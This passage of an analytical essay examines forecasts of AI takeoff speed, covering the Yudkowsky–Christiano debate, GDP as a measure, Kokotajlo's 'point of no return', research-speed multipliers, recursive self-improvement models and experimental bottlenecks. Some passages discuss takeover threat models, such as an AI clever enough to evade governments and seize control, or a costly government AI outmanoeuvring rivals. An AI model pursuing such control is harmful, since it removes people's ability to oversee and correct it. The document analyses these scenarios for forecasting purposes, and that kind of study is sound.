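Part of Yudkowsky's case was about regulation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then wait years for permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would achieve little. He thought aviation and house building had the same problem. An AI that could speed up the whole economy would have to be clever enough to get around governments, he argued, and by then it would be clever enough to take over. Christiano replied that people could still build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might forbid this construction, but he thought it improbable that all of them would.

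Yudkowsky also argued that a small improvement in AI could have an abrupt effect. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing at 1.001. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas companies will make even their early AI systems as useful as they can. He expected that AI would at some point double the speed of AI research, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If an AI could improve itself out of control in a day, a worse one built years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have done it first.

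They also disagreed about where breakthroughs come from. Yudkowsky pointed to the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor, both odd prototypes at the edge of much larger fields. He thought the AI that ended the world might be a similar side project next to a trillion-dollar industry. Christiano thought such surprises happen mainly where few people are working, because once companies have invested trillions, somebody has usually already tested the ideas that cost little to try.

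Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something to bet on and found little, partly because Yudkowsky's scenario has no economic sign before the end. Yudkowsky conceded that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano accepted that a very abrupt takeoff was likely if people at first could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later began to.

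Even if Christiano is right on every point, we would know only that fast growth comes before overwhelmingly powerful AI, not how long before. Nanotechnology could follow the four-year doubling by one year or by twenty.

### What GDP counts

The premise that GDP measures the market value of output is correct, but the way statisticians calculate growth makes it even less informative about technology than the premise suggests. Growth in real GDP, which leaves out general inflation, is an average of the growth in everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it:

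*g* = *σ*₁*g*₁ + *σ*₂*g*₂ + …

Here *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, *σ*₁ is its share of total spending, and so on. Doubling the quantity of a good that accounts for 1% of spending adds one percentage point to growth. Even a remarkable good adds nothing to growth until people buy it, because its share of spending is zero.

An average also hides how far a technology has advanced. Suppose a basket of goods costs $100 and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as many baskets as before. If AI made that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would cost just over $50, and the money would buy about twice as many as before. Output would be only about 10% higher than in the first case, even though that half of the basket would be a thousand times cheaper.

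New products can even lower GDP growth. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows 1% a year. As people get their fill of food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Everyone is still better off, because they have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music. Epoch AI makes the same point about AI in a note to its essay on AI futurism, arguing that an economy could automate everything and explode in every intuitive sense while real GDP growth fell.

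Trammell also finds it plausible that self-replicating robots would make GDP growth extremely fast. If machines automate everything, his middle range for the peak growth rate runs from ten times today's rate to a trillion times. He gives a chance of about one in three that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or flight paths for private jets, permanently keeps growth from rising more than tenfold. Because the range is so wide, nobody could infer from a growth rate which technologies had been invented.

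Ordinary mismeasurement is a smaller problem. In a discussion of *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, one participant points out that economists' estimates of what people would pay for free goods such as email and social media are too small to change growth figures much, and that the figures for the 1700s and 1800s have the same flaw. But Trammell's objection would apply even if statisticians measured every free good perfectly, because growth would still depend on which goods people want next and the order in which inventors produce them. He accepts that GDP is a good guide to which of two countries is richer in a given year, and to whether one country has become richer over a century. But forecasters have to compare possible futures, and GDP is a poor guide for that.

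### Power before growth

The other premise, that a decisive technology can exist before anyone sells it widely, is close to Kokotajlo's December 2020 argument against GDP as a metric. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

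Kokotajlo gives many ways in which AI could become powerful enough to be decisive before economic growth speeds up. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be worth the money as the power behind a political faction, but AI has to be cheaper than human workers to speed up the whole economy. New products need design, testing and factories before they affect growth, which can take longer than a conquest like that of Mexico, which Cortés completed in two years. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI research off the market.

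In one of his scenarios, companies take several years to deploy new robots and self-driving cars. By the time these machines affect growth, much better AI has produced swarms of nanobots, and world growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. In another, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, although the contest for control ended almost at once.

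Kokotajlo's historical parallel is the European conquests. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. A reader of Kokotajlo's post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14% a year. At that rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, while common estimates of actual growth over that period are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the parallel supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output.

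Another reader of Kokotajlo's post cited research on how inventions such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo can reduce output at first, because firms have to pay to reorganise. Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought AI products would be much quicker to develop than earlier products, so companies could put each generation to use in the months or years before a much better one appeared.

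A better answer to Kokotajlo than any of these is that advanced technology needs an industrial base. GDP includes the construction of mines, chip factories and power stations as investment, even if the final product is never sold. It also includes government weapons programmes. If the base has to be very large, nobody could build it without affecting GDP.

This is convincing for some technologies. If a country outgrows its rivals with robots and solar panels, the industrial base is the decisive capacity, and its growth will show in production figures. It may show later in total GDP, because the country can convert existing factories before it builds new ones. Christiano himself guessed that steel production might stay flat or fall during an AI boom, as manufacturers switched to making computers. The argument is much less convincing for nanotechnology. If a laboratory could build one machine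 that copies itself, most of the industrial base would be built after the invention.

A growth forecast can at least give an earliest date if we know how much industry the technology needs. If a project required 1,000 times today's industrial capacity, and capacity grew by 30% a year, the project would not be possible for about 26 years. But engineers would have to supply the figure of 1,000.

### Two worlds with the same growth

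Two worlds could both start with output of $100 trillion and grow by 30% a year for five years, to about $371 trillion, with the same AI systems and the same number of robots. In one, a laboratory spends $100 billion a year on nanotechnology and in the fifth year completes a machine that can build copies of itself out of common chemicals. In the other, the same scientists work on batteries with the same budget.

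The laboratory's budget is about 0.03% of world output in the fifth year. GDP includes this spending in both worlds, so measured growth is 30% in both. Even if statisticians missed the entire budget that year, measured growth would be only a few hundredths of a percentage point lower.

Someone who correctly predicted 30% growth would have been right in both worlds without knowing which one they were in. To find out, they would have had to study the nanotechnology itself. Growth in the two worlds might diverge in the sixth year, as the machines multiply, but it might not even then if the owner used the machines to disable rival armies and sold nothing.

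### Modelling the technology itself

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed studying the technologies directly. Its essay splits the usual prediction into two claims. The first is that automated AI research will soon produce AI far better than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible from the empirical work it has done and read. The second is that enough of these AIs could build nanotechnology or a Dyson swarm within a couple of years. This assumes that such projects are held back mainly by a shortage of brilliant workers, which hardly anybody has checked. A nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, no matter who does the work, yet forecasters have thought very little about how hard particular technologies are, compared with how hard they have thought about how good AI will be.

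Researchers using this method first choose a technology and define it concretely. Epoch AI's example is an interstellar probe that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials, and launch them at a large fraction of the speed of light. Next, the researchers state their assumptions about AI, for example that each AI can do any job a person can do remotely and needs one H100, a chip that data centres use for AI. They could also specify how many AIs there are, how fast they work, and what robots or instruments they control. Finally, they estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources the AIs would need.

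Changing one assumption at a time then shows which ones matter. If AIs that work at human speed would need 20 years and AIs that work 100 times faster would need 18, most of the delay comes from something other than thinking. Epoch AI knows of only one person who has published such an analysis, Damon Binder, who studied energy production after human-level AI. Epoch AI thinks comparisons with living things are weak evidence on their own. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply very fast, but not whether an AI's factories could.

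Epoch AI argues that modelling weaker AI is informative even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, just as a beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's moves. If a billion AIs, each as good as the top human experts, could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level AIs would need 30 years, a superintelligence might still find a shorter route, but the study would identify the steps it had to shorten. People could then debate those steps instead of superintelligence in general.

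### Rockets, satellites and interstellar probes

The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, which means designing a machine that nobody can yet build, then using known physics to check whether it would work. Eric Drexler's nanotechnology designs are a well-known example. Epoch AI gives two cases in which the approach succeeded.

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His equation gives the speed a rocket gains as

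*Δv* = *u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the mass of the rocket with fuel, *m*₁ is its mass without fuel, and ln is the natural logarithm. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of up to about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh about 12 times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty stages. Gunpowder gives roughly one kilometre per second, for which the ratio would be more than 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder and recommend liquid fuel 41 years before any rocket reached space.

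Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, described geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before the first one was launched. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator goes round the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same place. Clarke worked out that three could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

Epoch AI's most ambitious example is a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. They drew on a 1980s design for a self-replicating probe, a procedure for taking planets apart, and biological replicators. They concluded from the physics that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. The study can't count as a success yet, because nobody has built anything of the kind.

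Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make its point, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Two successes show that the method can work, but nobody can calculate a success rate without a list of the failures. Epoch AI adds that futurists' forecasts have a better record than people might expect, and that its own task is in some ways easier than theirs because it has to show a plausible route to a technology, not say when the technology will exist.

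That defence does not cover the whole method, because the last step can be to estimate how long the AIs would take. Tsiolkovsky's equation relates speeds to masses, and no date follows from it. Rockets took 41 years and satellites 19 for reasons that were not in the calculations. The first rocket to reach space, in 1944, was a V-2, a missile that the German army funded during the war.

How long a design takes to build also depends on which steps have to wait for others and how often each one fails. Suppose a design needs 20 experiments, each taking three months and depending on the result of the one before. The experiments take five years even if every one succeeds the first time. AIs that think 100 times faster than people don't shorten this unless they can skip some experiments or find a quicker way to run them.

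## From superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence

An AI that understood chemistry better than any human might finish a design in far fewer than 20 experiments. The software stage, in which AI improves while running on existing chips, adds to the interval but can therefore also shorten the work that follows. Suppose AIs as good as the best human experts would need ten years to develop some technology, and superintelligent AIs would need four. If superintelligence arrives after one year, the technology could be ready in less than five years. If superintelligence takes eight years, the expert-level AIs will have done most of the work before it arrives.

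In the AI 2027 scenario, AI becomes a superhuman researcher in August 2027 and superintelligent that December. Robots and factories then multiply through 2028 and 2029. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the forecasters had no strong view on how long this expansion should last. They had modelled the earlier software stage in much more detail.

### Human years divided by a multiplier

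For each step between two milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need with no help from AI and no increase in staff or chips. They then estimate a progress multiplier, which is how many weeks of such human work equal one week of work with AI. Dividing the human time by the multiplier gives the calendar time. The multiplier rises during each step because the AI doing the research gets better.

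| Step | Human-only time, median | Human-only time, 80% range | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

They assumed that AI would match the best human coders in March 2027. Their median date was July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher and April 2028, nine months later, for superintelligence. The times in the table add up to less than six months because the medians of lopsided distributions do not generally add up to the median of the total. They gave superintelligence at least a 10% chance of arriving after 2100, assuming that nobody increases the computing power used for training.

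The first step is easy to check by hand. At a constant multiplier of 25, 19 years of human work would take 19 / 25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. At a constant 250 it would take four weeks. If the multiplier rises smoothly from *m*₁ to *m*₂, by the same percentage for each equal portion of the work, *H* human years take

*T* = *H* × (1/*m*₁ − 1/*m*₂) / ln(*m*₂/*m*₁).

For the first step this is 19 × (0.04 − 0.004) / 2.3, or about 0.3 years. The first tenth of the work takes 25 days and the last tenth takes three days. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the second step. It also explains the long tail, since a million human years of work would take about 1,700 calendar years even at the second step's multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think their upper limit for the second step is probably too high.

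The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI will match the median researcher at a leading company after ten years of accumulated research at the 2025 rate. They guess that humans would need five more years to match the best researcher, which would multiply accumulated research by 1.5, from 10 years' worth to 15. The next step covers twice that gap, so the factor applies twice. Accumulated research has to reach 15 × 1.5² = 33.75 years' worth, about 19 more than before. If the first gap took ten years instead of five, the next step would take 60. Their range for the first gap, from 1 to 25 years, gives 2.3 to about 390 years for the next step, so their guess about the first gap accounts for practically all the uncertainty in the human-only time.

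The multiplier of 25 rests mostly on small surveys. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Researchers who worked 30 times as fast on the same chips would then make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). Having 30 times as many of them would multiply progress by an estimated 3, and raising them all to the level of the best would multiply it by another 2.5. Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which would cut the total by about half, to 26. Another calculation, which multiplied many separate sources of speed, gave 417, but the forecasters rejected it as too high.

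The forecast was updated in December 2025 with a warning that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and a new model was published to replace it. Even if the old multipliers were right, they would apply only to research on AI algorithms, so a multiplier of 2,000 would not make chemistry research 2,000 times faster.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it catches up with the best humans in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Unlike the AI 2027 forecast, the model includes growth in computing power and treats experiments as a separate input to research.

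In the fastest simulations, better research taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the one before. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity". It happens only if taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Better coding contributes less and less, because the AIs have to wait for experiments to run.

The total time depends heavily on the ratio of each doubling's length to that of the one before. In the AI 2027 forecast this ratio was about 0.7, so if the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take a little over three months. In the new model's median case, the ratio is 1.2 when only taste is improving, and ten doublings take 26 months. With Lifland's parameters, the ratio is below 1 in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations are at least as fast as the AI 2027 forecast.

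Those parameters give a median of about five years from an automated coder to ASI, with a 26% chance that it takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three. Lifland raises these chances to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because AIs could choose research that needs fewer experiments. On AXRP he gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten. Kokotajlo's median is a year and a half.

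All these figures count from the automated coder, so they include the time it takes to reach the SAR. Subtracting one median date from another also doesn't give the length of a stage. Lifland's median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts in every field were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. His distributions for both dates have long tails, which push the medians apart.

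The speed of takeoff depends most on how much research taste AI gains as effective compute grows. Lifland said on AXRP that hardly anyone had studied this publicly. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Early results from a test of research taste later led Lifland to raise his estimate slightly. Newer versions of the model also account for the time it takes to train an AI with improved algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

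When the software stage will begin is a separate uncertainty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for relying too much on time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. Changing the assumption about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added estimates based on how much AI speeds up coding and on AI companies' revenue.

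### When software progress feeds on itself

Davidson's research equation, *A* = *c* × *Q*^*r*, shows under what conditions AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling then doubles the research done per month. But each new doubling also requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the last.

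With Davidson's fitted value of 1.25 for *r*, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, all doublings take the same time, and if it is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last. Progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, at least until software approaches its limits. This simple version ignores the efficiency lost by working in parallel and the need for experiments.

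Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train image recognition systems to a fixed standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI estimated a doubling every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The efficiency of running language models seemed to double every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that. Forethought chose a doubling time of about six months for both training and running. It concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so *r* is probably above 1.

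Outside AI, nearly half of the types of algorithms that researchers studied showed practically no improvement on large problems over several decades. The recent pace of algorithmic progress in AI might not continue if the field moves to a very different approach.

Research effort is harder to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that during steady growth *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Among the estimates it collects, software efficiency grows 3-fold a year for the first phase of training and up to 10-fold for all software. Staff at leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year, and the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Dividing the logarithm of software growth by the logarithm of staff or chip growth gives the following values of *r*.

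| Yearly growth in software efficiency | If effort grows with staff, doubling yearly | If effort grows with staff, tripling yearly | If effort grows with chips, 3.3-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Research needs both people and chips, so the right measure of effort is an average of the two, weighted by spending. AI companies have not published the numbers needed to calculate it.

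Kokotajlo and Lifland use an *r* of about 4 and report that Davidson lowered his estimate from 2 to 1.2. They think most of the difference comes from how to count new abilities. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing a modern algorithm needs to match an old system. The gain might be far larger if measured by how much more computing the old algorithm would need to match a modern system. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who they think could study for billions of years without playing as well as the top computer programs. This is a good reason to expect efficiency figures to understate progress, but it doesn't show by how much.

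### Computing power for experiments

Twice as many AI researchers will not do twice as much research if they must share the same chips for their experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention two critics, Erdil and Barnett, who expect *r* to be near or below 1 after accounting for this limit. Erdil and Barnett think software efficiency would improve less than tenfold before a software explosion died out.

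Cunningham and colleagues account for this bottleneck by multiplying *r* by two other quantities: the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%, and the percentage by which capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips only if the product of all three is above 1. Suppose *r* is 1.6 and capabilities rise 1% for each 1% rise in efficiency, but a chip shortage limits the rise in research effort to 0.5% for each 1% rise in capabilities. The product is then 0.8, so progress does not keep accelerating.

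Forethought replies that better software also lets the same chips run more experiments, as it has in the past, and could shorten the months needed to train each new generation of AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AIs with better taste would choose more valuable experiments. If experiments take up half of researchers' time, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace of progress, but choosing experiments that are each ten times as valuable makes progress ten times as fast, even if no experiment runs faster.

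These replies show that research could speed up even with a fixed supply of chips, but not that experiments will improve or need less compute quickly enough. Attempts to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of chips have been inconclusive. Some evidence also suggests that algorithms have improved faster at the largest scale (2.5 times a year) than at small scale (1.5 times a year). If so, AIs that save chips by running small experiments may miss some of the most useful improvements.

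### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI research had already started to accelerate itself. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their calculation, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, each point had raised productivity by about 9%, although that figure had been rising. The index has recently gained about 15 points a year. At that pace, a 9% gain per point makes research about 3.6 times as productive after a year, and a 15% gain makes it about eight times as productive.

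The 9% relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which vary widely. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers who wrote the paper call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is more useful for deciding which quantities to measure than for judging how close AI is to the threshold.

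Fast progress alone is weak evidence that AI self-improvement is self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and expresses the result as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1 if ordinary research is productive enough, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

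*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes how the company's developers went from writing all their own code, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. That is a large change in how people work, but it does not show that AI can find important new ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but so far reaches only the low fruit. A company that gets such a robot may progress quickly at first, then slow down unless the robot learns to reach higher.

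METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements. A superhuman AI researcher would have to pass tests like this regularly, since most AI research at a leading company also starts from work experts have already refined.

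### From AI research to other fields

Lee's argument about chip factories implies that AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Progress in algorithms could then accelerate without a similar acceleration in chemistry or engineering.

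Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's computing needs to almost nothing would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", with progress slowing again until AI learns to improve the remaining process.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that skill in AI research will mostly carry over to other fields. They measure the last step to ASI in jumps, where one jump is the distance from a SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher. They allow 1.5 jumps for the step, including only about half a jump for extending the AI's ability to every other cognitive task. With their median values, humans would need about 80 years for 1.5 jumps, slightly less than the median of 95 from their simulations, and about 350 years for three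 jumps. At multipliers of 250 to 2,000, needing three jumps instead of 1.5 would raise the calendar time from seven weeks to seven months.

Seven months is still short, but the calculation assumes that better algorithms can supply whatever the AI lacks, including the unwritten know-how of laboratories and factories.

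## How far AI can shorten research that needs experiments

However much a chemist knows, they still have to wait for a reaction to finish. Faster thinking shortens only the part of a research programme spent thinking. The time AI can save therefore depends on how much of the programme is physical work and how much faster that work can be done.

### Thinking time and physical time

Suppose people would need *T* years to complete a programme. Let *c* be the share of that time they spend on thinking, such as reading, designing and analysing, and let *e* be the share they spend on physical work, such as growing cells, building instruments and running tests. The two shares add up to 1. If AI makes thinking *s* times as fast and physical work *p* times as fast, the programme takes

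*T′* = *T* × (*c*/*s* + *e*/*p*).

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much sooner a program finishes when only part of it runs faster.

A 20-year programme that is half thinking and half physical work would take 10.1 years with an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as people, if the physical work went no faster. All but five weeks of that would be physical work. The programme would take 5.1 years if the physical work went twice as fast, and 2.1 years if it went five times as fast. An AI that thought a million times as fast as people would save only about five more weeks in each case.

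These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the two shares for nanotechnology or any other decisive technology, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table holds the speedup in thinking at 100-fold and varies the rest.

| Physical share of a 20-year programme | Physical work no faster | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
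| 50% | 10.1 years | 5.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 80% | 16.0 years | 8.0 years | 3.2 years |

Scientists also think while their experiments run, so the thinking share should include only the time when physical work can't proceed until someone makes a decision. That may be much less than the hours scientists spend at their desks.

The formula also treats the amount of physical work as fixed, although AI might make some of it unnecessary. If AI needed only a quarter of the experiments in the evenly split programme and ran them twice as fast, the programme would take 1.35 years instead of 5.1.

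### Experiments in parallel and in series

Some experiments can run at the same time, while others have to wait for earlier results. A laboratory might have to test 1,000 materials in ten rounds of 100, because the results of each round determine what to test in the next. If each test takes a week, a laboratory with one test bench needs 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years. With 100 benches it needs ten weeks, and with 10,000 it still needs ten, because no round can start before the previous one ends.

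Extra benches can save a little more time if the laboratory runs the next experiment for every possible result before it knows the actual one. If each experiment has four possible results, the laboratory can run the first experiment and all four possible second ones together. That takes five experiments instead of two. Doing three steps at once takes 21 experiments, and doing ten at once takes about 350,000. The method fails if the second experiment uses something the first one produces, such as a new cell line or a purer material.

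More laboratories and robots therefore help most with research that has many tests and few rounds.

### Doing fewer experiments

By choosing better experiments, AI could reduce the number of rounds needed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to designing them and analysing the data. AI could also look for unnoticed results in old data.

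Laboratory records are poorly suited to training AI to predict the results of experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that biologists describe their methods in prose that follows no standard, rarely publish failed experiments, and collect only a small fraction of the data they could. An AI that hasn't seen failed experiments will be worse at predicting which new ones will fail.

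Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which scientists used to find mostly by growing crystals and photographing them with X-rays. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. According to Inference Magazine, someone asked in 2014 how to automate this work would probably have explained how hard it is for a robot to grow crystals, without considering that the shapes might be found without crystals.

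AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein shapes that scientists had already found through years of experiments. A field without such a collection would have to build one before it could copy AlphaFold's success. Experiments also still reveal details that matter for drug design and that AlphaFold's predictions lack.

### The tasks that AI cannot speed up

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much faster research goes when machines become much better at some of its tasks. To combine the tasks, he uses the same kind of formula that Davidson uses for economic output, but calls the measure of substitutability *θ* (theta) instead of *ρ*. When *θ* is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of the work done on each task, as in Amdahl's law.

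The choice of mean greatly affects the result. If two equally important tasks each start at 1 and the first rises without limit, their geometric mean (a *θ* of 0) also rises without limit, but their harmonic mean stays below 2.

In Jones's main example, machines account for a third of research spending and *θ* is −1. If every machine became infinitely good at its present tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone gives a factor of 1.5, because a third of the time disappears and the rest is unchanged. Jones gets another factor of 1.5 because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. That second gain depends on whether money can speed those tasks up, which it can if the laboratory needs more technicians, but not if it's waiting for one round of experiments to finish before starting the next.

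Better AI does not directly improve some research machines, such as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, the gain falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table gives the upper limits in Jones's example, on the generous assumption that all machines, including the microscopes, become infinitely productive.

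| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible increase in the speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold increase is impossible in this example until machines take over slightly more than half of the human tasks. If they take over 60%, the machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80% only about ten times. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For physical research, this makes robots, or people following an AI's instructions, at least as important as further gains in intelligence.

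The evidence for a *θ* of about −1 comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They found values below zero in every field, typically near −1. However, they compared teams of people with different abilities, not laboratories with different machines. Jones also argues that a computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy millions of times better than they used to. He thinks AlphaFold has had a similarly limited effect on drug design as a whole.

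Neither example includes a machine that could redesign the whole research process. Economists still had to decide what to calculate when arithmetic became faster, but a superhuman AI could abandon a slow method and look for another. If it found one, the research would no longer consist of the same tasks.

### Fifty to 100 years of biology in five to ten

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He imagines millions of AIs that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners, work 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and can direct laboratory robots or tell human scientists which experiments to run.

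Even so, Amodei expects only about a tenfold acceleration, because he thinks other things will limit progress once intelligence is plentiful, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data do not exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people and laws slow the work. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around the laws of physics.

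His argument for a tenfold gain is that a few discoveries, often by the same small group of people, account for much of the progress in biology. Many of them could have come years earlier, so he thinks more talent would produce them faster. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. AIs could pursue a huge number of projects at once, but each project would still need a minimum number of experiments in sequence.

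A tenfold increase in overall biological progress could come mostly from running more projects at once. But a forecast of one decisive technology depends on the minimum time for a single project, which Amodei's figure for biology as a whole does not provide.

Much of the dispute about Amodei's forecast concerns medical trials, which matter less here because a government that wants a new weapon or a self-replicating factory does not need a drug regulator's approval. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need large studies to detect the benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. Inference Magazine replies that excellent medicines can also take many years. The inventors of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, first filed patents in 2008, but large-scale use began only in the past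 few years. A malaria vaccine spent 23 years in trials.

### A century of technology in a decade

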